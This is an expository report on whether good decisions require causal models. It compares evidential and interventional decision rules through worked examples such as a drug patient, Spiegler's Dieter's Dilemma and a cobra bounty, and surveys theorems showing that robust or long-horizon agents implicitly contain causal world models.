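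Another objection is that A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independencies, so a causal graph must contain more than independencies. One answer is to add the agent's decision as a cause of A. The decision is then correlated with C on the first graph but not on the second. Adding the switch F to the drug graphs had the same effect. This answer works for an agent that already knows what its decision is correlated with, but the drug patient's records do not show that.

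One commenter argues that the agent also needs causal knowledge to identify the inputs to its decision. The reply is that these inputs are just its observations and its policy, which every decision maker needs. That is reasonable for inputs the agent can observe, but it leaves the same gap as Eells's defence. As another commenter points out, an agent without access to some of its inputs cannot condition on them, and so has no reason to ignore the correlations they produce.

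Problems also arise when an agent knows all its inputs and follows its policy without error, because it can then work out what it will do. Every other act has probability zero, so the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given that act is undefined. A commenter suggests adding a little randomness to the agent's acts and letting the randomness shrink towards zero. A structural model avoids the problem because its equations give an outcome for every act, including those the agent never performs.

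Christiano acknowledges that the rules can disagree, as when two agents are identical and their decisions are therefore strongly correlated. He says an evidential agent would be inclined to treat its decision as "causing" the other's, whereas a causal agent would ignore the correlation.

### Conditioning on the act and its background

Huber gives an exact sense in which intervening is a kind of conditioning. A structural model has exogenous variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and endogenous ones, which the equations determine. Writing u for a full set of values of the exogenous variables, his result is

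P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) · P(u), summed over u.

The weights P(u) are the same for every act because an intervention leaves the background unchanged. Huber's interpretation is that someone who intervenes learns both that a is true and that something has made it true, and that a rational agent should condition on its total evidence. On this view, the version of causal decision theory that goes back to Glymour and Meek is a kind of evidential decision theory.

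Huber says the agent must classify the variables as exogenous or endogenous but needs no graph or further causal assumptions. The classification is a causal judgement, though a smaller one than drawing every arrow in a graph. The exogenous variables must also include everything that, together with the act, determines the outcome. The drug patient has no records of most of these variables.

An agent with a graph and probabilities but no equations can use the act's direct causes in place of u. The drug patient would then adjust for blood pressure on one graph and use the raw rates on the other, so they have to know the direction of the arrow before they know what to condition on.

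The version with exogenous variables has another difficulty. In an ordinary structural model, u also determines the act. If a patient's background leads them to refuse the drug, taking it with that background has probability zero, so P(y | a, u) is undefined as a ratio. Huber acknowledges that some of the conditional probabilities may be undefined and notes that the agent can consult the causal model instead, but then the agent needs the model after all. Huber's companion note, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, avoids the problem by giving positive probability to worlds that violate the equations, but the proposition the agent conditions on is then defined only relative to a particular causal model.

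### When it is best to leave things alone

Vassend argues that some causal reasoning cannot be imitated by conditioning on confounders. His example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. The owner reasons that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that tinkering would make it less likely to work. They conclude, without needing exact probabilities, that they should leave it alone.

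Vassend translates the two premises into evidential terms as P(works | leave) = P(works) and P(works | tinker) < P(works). Suppose the computer gets through a week without freezing with probability 2/3 if left alone and 1/3 if the owner tinkers. The overall probability is a weighted average of the two, so any chance of tinkering puts it below the 2/3 that the first premise requires. Vassend concludes that the premises contradict each other under the evidential rule. His proof needs one qualification, because the premises are consistent if the owner is certain not to tinker, though such an owner is no longer deciding.

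The interventional rule avoids this difficulty. Vassend describes a mechanism that works when one part, X, matches another, U, which influences X. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either of two positions and X matches it 90 per cent of the time. Forcing X into either position removes U's influence on it, so the chance of a match falls to 50 per cent. Going to the cinema changes nothing in the graph, so the chance stays at 90 per cent.

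An evidential theorist can give up the first premise and say that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. If the owner thinks they are as likely to tinker as not, their overall credence that it works is 1/2, and conditioning on leaving it alone raises this to 2/3. The owner still makes the right choice. Vassend objects that the owner's credence about the computer would then depend on predictions about their own behaviour, so they could not simply match it to the computer's past record. But they could match P(works | leave) to the record, because nobody tinkered during the weeks it covers.

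Vassend replies to proposals like this that we must ask how the agent justifies its conditional probabilities. If it may use any causal reasoning, it can copy every recommendation of causal decision theory, for instance by setting P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)). The difference between the theories then almost disappears. His example shows that the owner needs a reason to think the computer will carry on as before if left alone, and the obvious reason is that going to the cinema has no effect on it. The example does not show that the evidential rule selects the wrong act.

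### Records of people who chose in the same way

An evidential agent could do without such reasons if it had the right records. Suppose the hospital also followed patients who read the same figures and then chose for themselves, without a recommendation. A patient who sees themselves as the next in this series can take P(y | a) directly from the recovery rates. They must judge that they resemble the others, but they need no view about what causes what.

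The records must concern the same decision the agent faces. A comment on Christiano's post gives the example of people using prediction markets to decide whether to support a policy. The market estimates what will happen if politicians adopt the policy, but the politicians' decision may be evidence of something that a voter's support is not evidence of.

Even with the right records, the patient must accept whatever correlations they contain. If the people who chose the drug still tended to have high blood pressure, for reasons nobody had identified, they might recover less often than those who refused. The evidential patient would then turn down a drug that helps in both blood-pressure groups. The patient could object that the drug did not cause the lower recovery rate, but that is a causal judgement. An agent can therefore decide without causal judgement only if it acts on correlations without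 asking where they come from.

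## What happens when the agent's model is wrong

An agent can apply the interventional rule correctly and still choose badly because its causal graph is wrong. If a drug patient has two main graphs and is sure of the wrong one, they lose 10 units by refusing a drug that helps, or 17 by taking one that does harm. A patient who chooses only once will probably never discover the mistake, because they could recover or not under either graph. An agent that makes the same choice many times has a better chance of noticing, but its choices also affect what it observes.

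### How choices reveal a graph

In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) study an agent that uses observational data and its own causal graph, which it never questions, to predict the results of its acts. In their example, a doctor treating Alzheimer's disease has data on 80 patients and on two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, plaques and tangles.

| | Patients | Healthy |
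|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 30 | 60 per cent |
| Plaque, no tangles | 10 | 70 per cent |
| No plaque, tangles | 10 | 20 per cent |
| Plaque and tangles | 30 | 30 per cent |

One treatment almost always clears the plaque and the other almost always leaves it. A doctor who thinks the treatment also affects tangles predicts that 50 per cent of patients will be healthy with the treatment that clears plaque and 40 per cent with the other. A doctor who thinks the tangles came first, and influenced who got which treatment, predicts 40 per cent with the treatment that clears plaque and 50 per cent with the other. As with the drug patient's two graphs, the doctors rank the treatments in opposite orders, so an onlooker can tell from a doctor's choice which graph that doctor is using.

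The onlooker can learn more by changing the data the doctor sees. Suppose plaque is unrelated to treatment, tangles and health in these datasets. If the doctor never prefers one treatment to another when choosing from these datasets, every causal chain from treatment to health in the doctor's graph must pass through plaque. Ellis and Thysen prove that choices of this kind identify the confounders the doctor adjusts for and the shortest causal chains to the outcome.

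An agent's choices do not reveal the whole graph. A doctor who thinks that plaque harms health both directly and by producing tangles makes the same choices as one who thinks the harm is all direct, because both rely on the overall link between plaque and health. The proofs also assume that if two variables in the graph cause a third, an arrow joins those two.

### A mistake that the agent's own data support

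In a second version of the model, the data come from the agent's own past choices. Ellis and Thysen take this idea from the economist Ran Spiegler. In his *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2014), an agent is in "personal equilibrium" if the data its choices produce, interpreted through its graph, give it reason to keep choosing as it does.

*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) gives a numerical example called the Dieter's Dilemma. A person is healthy half the time and can take a dietary supplement that has no effect on their health. A chemical in their blood reaches an abnormal level only when they are ill and have not taken the supplement. The true causal graph is supplement → chemical ← health, but the person reverses the second arrow and believes supplement → chemical → health.

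Suppose they take the supplement on 900 of 1,000 days and forget it on the other 100.

| | Days healthy | Days ill |
|---|---|---|
| Took it, chemical normal | 450 | 450 |
| Forgot it, chemical normal | 50 | 0 |
| Forgot it, chemical abnormal | 0 | 50 |

The person is healthy on 500 of the 950 days with a normal level (about 53 per cent) and on none of the days with an abnormal level. The supplement always keeps the level normal, and without it the level is normal half the time. They use their graph to predict that they will be healthy 53 per cent of the time with the supplement and 26 per cent without it. If a healthy day is worth 1 and each dose subtracts 0.1, taking the supplement seems to be worth 0.43 and skipping it 0.26, so they keep taking it. In fact, taking it is worth 0.4 and skipping it is worth 0.5.

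They can't detect the error from their overall forecast, because with these habits they expect to be healthy on half of all days, and they are. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reports a general result of Spiegler's that explains this. An agent always gets the overall frequency of each variable right if its graph has an arrow between every two variables that cause the same third variable.

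The mistake shows up only when the person compares their health on days with and without the supplement, and their graph gives them no reason to do this. They were healthy on 450 of the 900 days with the supplement and on 50 of the 100 days without it, half the days in each case. Someone with a cruder graph, with just one arrow from the supplement to health, would make this comparison and stop taking the supplement. Spiegler suggests that people may fail to make it because they focus on other relationships as a result of their model, or because they have no data on the supplement and health together.

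If taking a dose lowered utility by 0.3, neither always taking the supplement nor never taking it would be stable. Someone who hardly ever took it would be healthy on nearly every day when their level was normal, so they would expect the supplement to raise their chance of health by about 0.5 and would start taking it. Someone who nearly always took it would expect a gain of only about 0.25 and would stop. In equilibrium, they would take it two thirds of the time.

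An agent's habits can also determine which belief it ends up with. In an example from Ellis and Thysen, a new treatment cures everyone but always causes plaque. With the old treatment, half the patients get plaque and are ill, and three quarters of the others are healthy, so 37.5 per cent are healthy overall. The doctor believes that treatment affects health only through plaque. If the doctor gives the old treatment to 990 of 1,000 patients, 505 patients have plaque, of whom only the ten who got the new treatment are healthy. The doctor then predicts that the new treatment would leave 2 per cent of patients healthy, against 38 per cent for the old one. If the doctor instead gives the new treatment to 990 patients, nearly everyone with plaque is healthy and the new treatment looks better. With some randomness in the doctor's choices, there are three equilibria, in which the doctor prescribes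 the old treatment almost never, about a third of the time or almost always.

Experiments only partly support this account of people. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a test of the Dieter's Dilemma in which changes to the set-up moved people's choices in the predicted direction, but by much less than the theory implied. Anyone who thinks the supplement works through the chemical should also think it makes no difference once the chemical level is fixed, but the participants' beliefs did not fit this pattern.

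### How acting can reduce the cost of a mistake

The agent's influence on its own data can also protect it from error. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2023) considers agents who control for the wrong variables. Suppose a confounder affects an outcome, the act does not, and only some agents can observe the confounder before acting. These agents control for it when they study the data, so they see that the act is useless and don't perform it. The other agents can't make their act depend on something they don't observe. The act is therefore no longer related to the confounder, and even a simple comparison of outcomes gives the right answer.

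The protection is complete only if the agents have no other reason to vary their acts and, roughly speaking, some of them control for more variables than others. If different agents control for different variables, the loss can be as large as without any such feedback. The drug patient may have no protection either. If headaches from high blood pressure make people want the drug, the misleading correlation persists whatever anyone believes about it.

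Spiegler gives a different example in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021). People forecast inflation from the growth of the money supply. They believe that employment drives inflation, when in fact inflation drives employment. Their forecast turns out to be

θ / (1 + τ(1 − λ)),

where θ is the correct forecast, τ compares the random variation in inflation with that in employment, and λ is the extent to which expecting inflation cancels its effect on employment. Suppose τ is 1 and the correct forecast is 4 points above average. If expectations have no effect on employment, λ is 0 and people forecast 2 points. If only unexpected inflation affects employment, λ is 1 and they forecast 4, despite their mistake. Their graph treats employment as unrelated to the money supply. This is false if λ is 0, but if λ is 1, their own forecasts cancel the connection and make it true.

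### Results that no model explains

The agents described so far never give up their graphs, but *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies one that does. This agent has a credence in each of several structural models. After each result, it discards the models on which that result was impossible and raises or lowers its credence in the others according to how probable they made the result. If the result was impossible on every model it held, it switches to a fallback set of credences. These describe how the agent will react, but it does not foresee the switch or plan for it.

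In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. His model predicts that hunting will eliminate the snakes, for a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. It leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the bounty. They do, many of the snakes escape, and his utility is −5. Because this result had probability zero under his model, he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

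A mistaken agent may never get such a surprise. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as both the tribe's model and the true one predict. Only skipping the ritual would produce a result that contradicts the tribe's model, and the tribe has no reason to skip it, since it expects a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's best act, given its beliefs, produces results that leave those beliefs unchanged. The tribe has no evidence against its model, unlike the dieter, who has such evidence but does not look at it.

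The agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part and the true model is among those it could adopt, because it has a finite number of models and every change of belief eliminates at least one. If chance plays a part, the agent may never reach a steady state.

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and each press wins either 1 or nothing. The agent considers two models. In one, pressing the right button wins 75 per cent of the time and pressing the left wins 50 per cent of the time. In the other, the figures are swapped. Both models are false, because pressing either button actually wins half the time. But any series of wins and losses is possible under either model, so the agent never has to abandon both.

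While the agent presses the right button, each win multiplies the odds in favour of the "right is better" model by 1.5, and each loss halves them. A win and a loss together therefore multiply the odds by 0.75. Since wins and losses are equally common in the long run, the agent comes to favour the other model and moves to the left button. The same thing happens there, so it keeps switching forever.

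Switching does not reduce the agent's earnings, because both buttons pay the same, but the false models could still do harm. Whatever the agent's credences in them, it expects the better-looking button to pay at least 62.5 per cent of the time. If offered 0.6 for certain in each round, it would refuse every time and go on earning 0.5 on average. After 1,000 rounds it would have about 500 wins, when it had expected at least 625. It would not respond to this shortfall, because it compares the models only with each other and never checks whether both are predicting badly.

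Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It estimates how likely each act is to produce a surprise, and how much it would gain from one. The tribe might skip the ritual once as an experiment, but only if they thought a surprise likely or valuable enough to justify the risk that the sun wouldn't rise.

### Repeated losses to a predictor

Some losses are harder to blame on the model. In an example from an online discussion of causal decision theory, an agent repeatedly chooses 0 or 1 after a nearly perfect predictor has guessed its choice. The agent gains 3 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. Suppose it can also stop playing, which is worth 0. The agent treats the guess as independent of its choice, so by its reckoning at least one of the numbers always has a 50% or better chance of beating the predictor. Choosing that number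 then seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is more than stopping, so the agent keeps playing and nearly always loses.

One side takes the causal model as given, as philosophers usually do, and blames the theory for the agent's losses. The other side replies that a real agent has to learn its model and would revise it after repeated losses. In this side's proposal, the agent also considers graphs with an arrow from its decision to the prediction, finds that they forecast its results better, and stops playing. It would learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem in the same way.

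*Since when does CDT include backtracking on noticing other people's predictive inconsistency?*, a comment on the earlier post about this game, accepts that the example works against the conventional version of causal decision theory (CDT) but argues that a sensible version already takes account of how the agent deliberates.

An experiment could show whether the extra arrow is correct. Suppose that after the prediction, an outsider sets the agent's number by tossing a coin. If the predictor is still nearly always right, the agent's original graph was wrong about what happens when someone sets the number, and the interventional rule gives good advice once the agent corrects the graph. If the predictor is right only half the time, the original graph was correct about interventions, and the agent loses because it applies the graph's forecast for interventions to a choice that the predictor foresaw.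 In that case, the fault lies in the rule, or in the assumption that the agent's choice is an intervention.

The same experiment would expose the dieter's mistake. If a coin decided when they took the supplement, they would be healthy half the time either way, whereas their graph predicts 53 and 26 per cent. A wrong model produces false forecasts of what happens when someone sets the act from outside, although the agent may never test those forecasts. If the rule is at fault, the agent can keep losing even when all these forecasts are correct.

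Adding a false arrow to the agent's model gets the agent out of the predictor's game, but it also makes the agent refuse a profitable offer. Suppose the outsider offers to choose the agent's number by coin toss in every round for a fee of 0.5. The offer is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per round to the agent. An agent that has learned the false arrow turns it down because it expects to lose the round as well as the fee.

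A defender of the interventional rule can also object that the example treats 0, 1 and stopping as three options in a single choice. The agent keeps playing only if it treats them this way. If it first decides whether to play and only then picks a number, its record shows that playing leads to a loss whichever number it picks, so under the rule it should stop.

### Mistakes that a state-based agent shares

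A state-based agent has no causal arrows to get wrong, but it can make most of the same mistakes in its list of states or its credences. If the drug raises blood pressure, a patient who uses blood pressure as the state will take the drug, just as they would with the wrong graph. A governor who listed states could just as easily leave out the one in which people breed cobras. The tribe could be certain that the sun needs the ritual to rise, and every sunrise would fit that belief. The agent with the two buttons could treat its two models as states without drawing a graph, and it would switch between the buttons in the same way. In the predictor's game, the states "it guessed 0" and "it guessed 1" lead to the same losses as the interventional rule.

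The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo give a general account of agents whose models are wrong, which they call Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent considers a set of probability distributions, which need not include the true one. It comes to believe whichever distribution is closest to the data its own acts produce, and those acts are the best ones given that belief. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that Spiegler's personal equilibrium is a special case, and that the general account does not require the agent to have a graph.

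A state-based agent can avoid the dieter's mistake more easily. A dieter could use the four response types as states, as the drug patient did. The dieter would naturally set credences in these states by comparing how often they were healthy on days with and without the supplement, and that comparison shows no benefit. They would go wrong only if they estimated the credences indirectly, from the chemical level.

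## Whether good decisions require a causal model

So far, this report has described an agent that builds a causal model, or a suitable list of states, before choosing an act. But an agent that reliably chooses well may have a causal model without having set out to build one.

### What the cook has to know

In *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, Shaffer (2009) argues that a rational decision maker must have some causal information. He uses Savage's omelette example, in which Savage treats an act as a function from states to consequences and so assumes that a rotten egg in the bowl ruins the omelette. Shaffer imagines a world with different laws, where adding a rotten egg to five good ones makes a good six-egg omelette, while six good eggs are always ruined.

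Shaffer gives the cook a credence of 0.5 that the egg is good and assigns a utility to each outcome. Under the ordinary laws, all three acts are worth 3.5. Under the odd laws, breaking the egg into the saucer is worth 2.5 and throwing it away is worth 4. (Shaffer gives 3.5 for breaking it into the bowl under these laws, but his utilities average 4.) Breaking the egg into the saucer is therefore as good as the other acts under the ordinary laws but the worst choice under the odd ones, and a cook who doesn't know which laws hold can't tell whether it is the worst choice.

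Shaffer also claims that a cook who knew no causal regularities would have no reason to expect cracking an egg to produce an omelette rather than gold or flying eggs. But the cook might expect an omelette because omelettes have followed in the past, and the evidential rule uses expectations of that kind. The cook does need information about what follows each act, but Shaffer needs a further argument to show that this information must be causal.

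The view Shaffer rejects comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought that an agent who uses the right states doesn't need causal knowledge. Suppose a smoker who cares about living to 65 is deciding whether to quit. Jeffrey replaces the states "lives to 65" and "dies before 65" with four states like the drug patient's response types. He held that the smoker then needs only statistics on how often smokers and people who quit live to 65.

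Following the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Shaffer replies that this works only if a disputed principle about conditionals holds and the original states are independent of the act. The drug example supports him, because listing the four response types doesn't tell the patient which recovery rates to use.

Shaffer also criticizes causal decision theory. To complete the table, the cook needs a probability for each claim of the form "if I did this in that state, this would result". Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, the probability of a conditional can't always equal a conditional probability, so the cook can't simply use the probability of the result given the act and the state. Shaffer finds fault with the other proposals, including imaging, and concludes that people who study planning should look outside decision theory.

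That conclusion is too strong for an agent with a structural model. The model's equations determine whether each such claim is true for each setting of the background terms. The claim's probability is the total probability of the settings that make it true, which need not equal a conditional probability. The agent still needs a way to get the equations.

### Reading a causal model from preferences

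The equations may already be implicit in the agent's preferences. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider an agent that can rank interventions, including conditional ones such as "if blood pressure is high, give the drug; otherwise do nothing". They infer the agent's causal beliefs from which interventions it is indifferent between.

Suppose a patient knows all the background facts and believes the drug will cure them. They would see no benefit in adding a second treatment that guarantees recovery and has no drawbacks. If they preferred both, they must think the drug might fail. In general, if adding "set Z to z" to an intervention makes no difference to the agent, Halpern and Piermont treat the agent as believing that the intervention alone would lead to z.

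They state five axioms:

1. Suppose two lists of acts amount to the same collection of simple interventions in every possible situation. If the agent likes each act in the first list at least as much as its counterpart in the second, except perhaps for the last pair, it must like the last act in the second list at least as much as the last act in the first.
2. For each setting of the background variables, the agent takes at most one complete description of the world seriously.
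3. After any intervention, every other variable has some value to which the agent could also set it without gain or loss.
4. Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
5. No chain of effects leads from a variable back to itself.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a structural model, a probability for each background setting and a utility for each outcome such that the agent ranks acts by

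Σ P(u) · U(the outcome of the act in background u), summed over settings u.

The background settings serve as Savage's states. The structural model supplies the function from states to consequences that Shaffer accused Savage of taking for granted.

The model is unique, at least for the backgrounds the agent takes seriously, if and only if the value in the third axiom is always unique. This condition is demanding, and a patient who cares about blood pressure only as a means to recovery violates it. Once recovery is guaranteed, they don't mind what their blood pressure is, so more than one model fits their preferences.

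The axioms also exclude a patient who is unsure whether the drug raises blood pressure or blood pressure influences who takes the drug. The second axiom rules out doubt about the equations. Treating the doubt as a background variable doesn't avoid the problem, because the drug would then affect blood pressure in some backgrounds and blood pressure would affect drug-taking in others. The fifth axiom forbids this, since it applies to all the backgrounds together.

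Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, defines causes by what a decision would change, as Heckerman and Shachter do, but obtains a causal graph instead of a set of equations. His agent first decides which variables to set and then bets money on the others. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first, while intervening to hold all the others fixed, changes how the agent bets on the second. Suppose the agent thinks that ability affects earnings only through education. Raising someone's ability would change the agent's bets on their earnings, but not if the agent had also fixed their education, so ability is not a direct cause of earnings.

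Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its list of variables includes every common cause. An agent that suspects an unknown influence has to add a variable for it. His three main axioms are that causation has no loops, that each direct cause gives information about its effect that the other causes don't, and that two variables are independent given their causes if neither causes the other. A unique causal graph represents the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the axioms.

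With a fourth axiom, one can also calculate the effects of interventions from the graph and ordinary probabilities. Under this axiom, given the values of all of a variable's direct causes, the agent's bets on that variable don't depend on whether the agent observed those values or set some of them itself.

Because Schenone's agent bets on every variable, its bets show what it expects about blood pressure even if it doesn't care about blood pressure for its own sake. Halpern and Piermont use only the agent's ranking of interventions, so they need the stronger condition to get a unique model.

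### Fitting a model and using one

Both theorems start from preferences the agent already has. The drug patient would need to know whether they would still want the drug if someone held their blood pressure at normal, or how they would bet on their blood pressure after taking the drug. They can hardly answer without an opinion about what causes what. An onlooker could use the answers to work out the patient's causal beliefs, but the theorems don't help the patient form those beliefs.

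The theorems also don't show that the agent represents anything like a graph or a set of equations internally. Halpern and Piermont's proof first represents the agent's preferences with possible worlds ranked by closeness, as in Lewis's theory of conditionals, and then converts the ranking into equations. The same preferences over single interventions therefore fit both kinds of model. Halpern and Piermont expect the two to differ when an agent intervenes several times in a row, because the order of two simple interventions can matter on Lewis's approach but not in a causal model.

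One can fit a model even to an agent that has learned nothing. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that one could assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. For instance, if the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, any choice maximises its expected utility.

The following table compares four people who often have to make choices about drugs. One follows a very long leaflet that lists the best choice for every possible change in circumstances.

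| Person | Do their choices fit some causal model? | Could an onlooker learn the true causal relations from their choices? | Do they consult a causal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates from a correct graph | Yes | Yes, from enough different cases | Yes |
| Follows the leaflet | Yes | Yes, from enough different cases | No |
| Calculates from a wrong graph | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | Yes, if all outcomes have the same utility | No | No |

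The person with the leaflet shows that someone can have all the information in a causal model without reasoning about causes. Whoever wrote the leaflet presumably had to either reason about causes or try a great many treatments.

### Coping with changed conditions

Most people can drive a car without knowing how the engine works, but they need to know more if it breaks down. Similarly, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent does well even after the world around it has changed, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model.

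Regret measures how far the agent's expected utility falls short of that of the best available policy, where a policy is a rule that gives an act for each observation. The agent's regret must be no more than some amount δ in every changed environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions.

The changes include forcing any variable in the environment to a fixed value, shifting it by a constant or swapping its values, and doing any of these with some probability. They apply even to variables the agent can't observe. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, swapped, set to yes or set to no, so ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million, not counting changes made with some probability.

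The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a patient will recover without the drug. Among patients whose blood pressure someone has set to normal, 80 per cent recover, so the forecaster guesses "recovers". Now suppose that someone also makes recovery impossible for a known share of these patients. A perfect forecaster will switch to "does not recover" when fewer than 62.5 per cent are left alone, because the overall recovery rate then falls below half (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). An observer who sees the forecaster switch at that point can calculate the original 80 per cent recovery rate.

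If someone sets blood pressure to high instead, 70 per cent of patients fail to recover and the forecaster guesses "does not recover". The onlooker then mixes in patients whose recovery is guaranteed. The forecaster switches to "recovers" when the other patients make up less than about 71 per cent of the mix. From this the onlooker can work out that their recovery rate is 30 per cent. Since nobody took the drug in either case, the difference between 80 and 30 per cent shows that blood pressure affects recovery by some route other than the drug.

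*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a forum post, explains why this should also work for more distant causes. To keep its utility high no matter what changes, the agent has to account for the things that affect its utility, then the things that affect those, and so on.

If the agent always chooses optimally, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, directly or indirectly. If its regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the onlooker may miss some weak arrows. The result holds for almost all decision problems of the kind considered, except those with finely balanced probabilities and utilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

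An agent that knows the best response to every intervention must already know a good deal about what interventions do. Still, it is surprising that observing one choice under many conditions reveals causal relations among variables the agent may never observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

However, the recovered model doesn't cover the effects of the agent's own act. The theorems assume that the act doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects utility. The assumption holds for a forecaster, whose guess doesn't affect whether the patient recovers, but not for the drug patient, who takes the drug in order to recover. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to extend to agents that affect their environment.

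Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives a procedure for recovering the model. Its stated assumptions include knowledge of the variables surrounding the act, the arrows between them and the probabilities of the act's direct effects.

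In their example, an agent controls a sprinkler and wants the grass to be wet without wasting water. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The procedure starts with the probability that the grass is wet with and without the sprinkler, and recovers how the chance of rain depends on the month. For the drug patient, it would start with the recovery rates for each combination of drug and blood pressure, which a patient without a model lacks. The procedure also requires an agent that always chooses optimally. In a shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan say they are working on a version for agents that sometimes choose suboptimally.

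### Pursuing long goals

The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues does cover the effects of the agent's acts. In it, the environment stays the same and the goals change. The agent sees the full state of the environment at every step, and each act leads to a new state with some fixed probability. The agent must be able to pursue goals of up to n steps and achieve them with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

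Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an agent can repeat an act 100 times and can aim for either more than 60 successes or at most 60. If the agent is good at such tasks and aims for more than 60, the act probably succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the choice with different thresholds narrows down the probability.

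If P is the true probability that an act leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose the probability P is 0.7 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the highest possible success rate. The error in the estimate of P is then at most about 0.22 with goals of up to 11 steps, and at most about 0.07 with goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that achieved only 10 per cent of the highest possible rate would have to handle goals of up to 901 steps to keep the error within 0.07. The probabilities of rare results are harder to recover, because the error can be large compared with a small probability.

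Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 acts. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the conditions of the theorem. The method's average error was still low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate results of its next act. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can estimate the probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices. The drug patient, who chooses once and wants to recover, is much like this agent. If the patient chooses correctly, we may learn which option gives them the better chance of recovery, but not how high either chance is.

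The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, whereas the patient doesn't know their own blood pressure. When the agent observes the whole state, there is no hidden confounder, so the probability of the next state given the act equals its probability under intervention. An agent that followed the evidential rule could therefore meet the theorem's conditions as easily as one that followed the interventional rule.

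Even this model leaves some causal questions open. If two variables change in the same step, the recovered probabilities are usually consistent with either one affecting the other. An agent can steer both variables perfectly without knowing which affects which. It would need to know the direction to handle every change that Richens and Everitt's theorem covers, so adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

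Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can respond directly to the world. If the theorem applies to an agent, Brooks could still be right about how that agent chooses, but its responses must contain the information that a model would provide.

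An agent may need a causal model and still be unable to learn one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't adapt to every change if its training data are compatible with more than one causal model. For example, the drug patient's 1,000 records fit both of the main graphs.

### Whether people consult causal models

Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) argue in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that people who deliberate use a simplified causal model and imagine intervening in it. A drug patient who reasoned this way would not treat their own choice as evidence about their blood pressure.

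Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, ran four experiments to test whether people think of their choices as interventions. In the first two, participants were given scenarios in which the causal structure could be separated from the statistical relation between acts and outcomes, and they based their choices on the causal structure. In the other two, participants treated choosing an act much as they treated an intervention on it, and the results suggested that they used causal models to work out what to expect. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss cases where people reason badly about the causal effects of their choices, including self-deception.

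These results support the interventional rule as a description of how people often think, but they don't show that it is the right rule. They also show little about how people form a causal model, because researchers told participants the causal structure in most of the early experiments of this kind.

Repeated decisions provide better evidence that people consult a model. Someone could learn from experience that one act usually has better results than another, and choose well without knowing why. If the problem then changed, they would have to start learning again, whereas someone who knew how the act worked could predict the effect of the change. Hagmayer and Meder found that participants used their causal knowledge in this way, and that their choices closely matched their beliefs about the causal structure. Those beliefs also affected how participants interpreted the results of their earlier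 choices, which could help a mistaken belief persist.

Consulting a causal model doesn't always lead to better choices. In experiments, causal information helped people with unfamiliar problems but sometimes made their choices worse on familiar subjects, such as health and money, where they already had beliefs.
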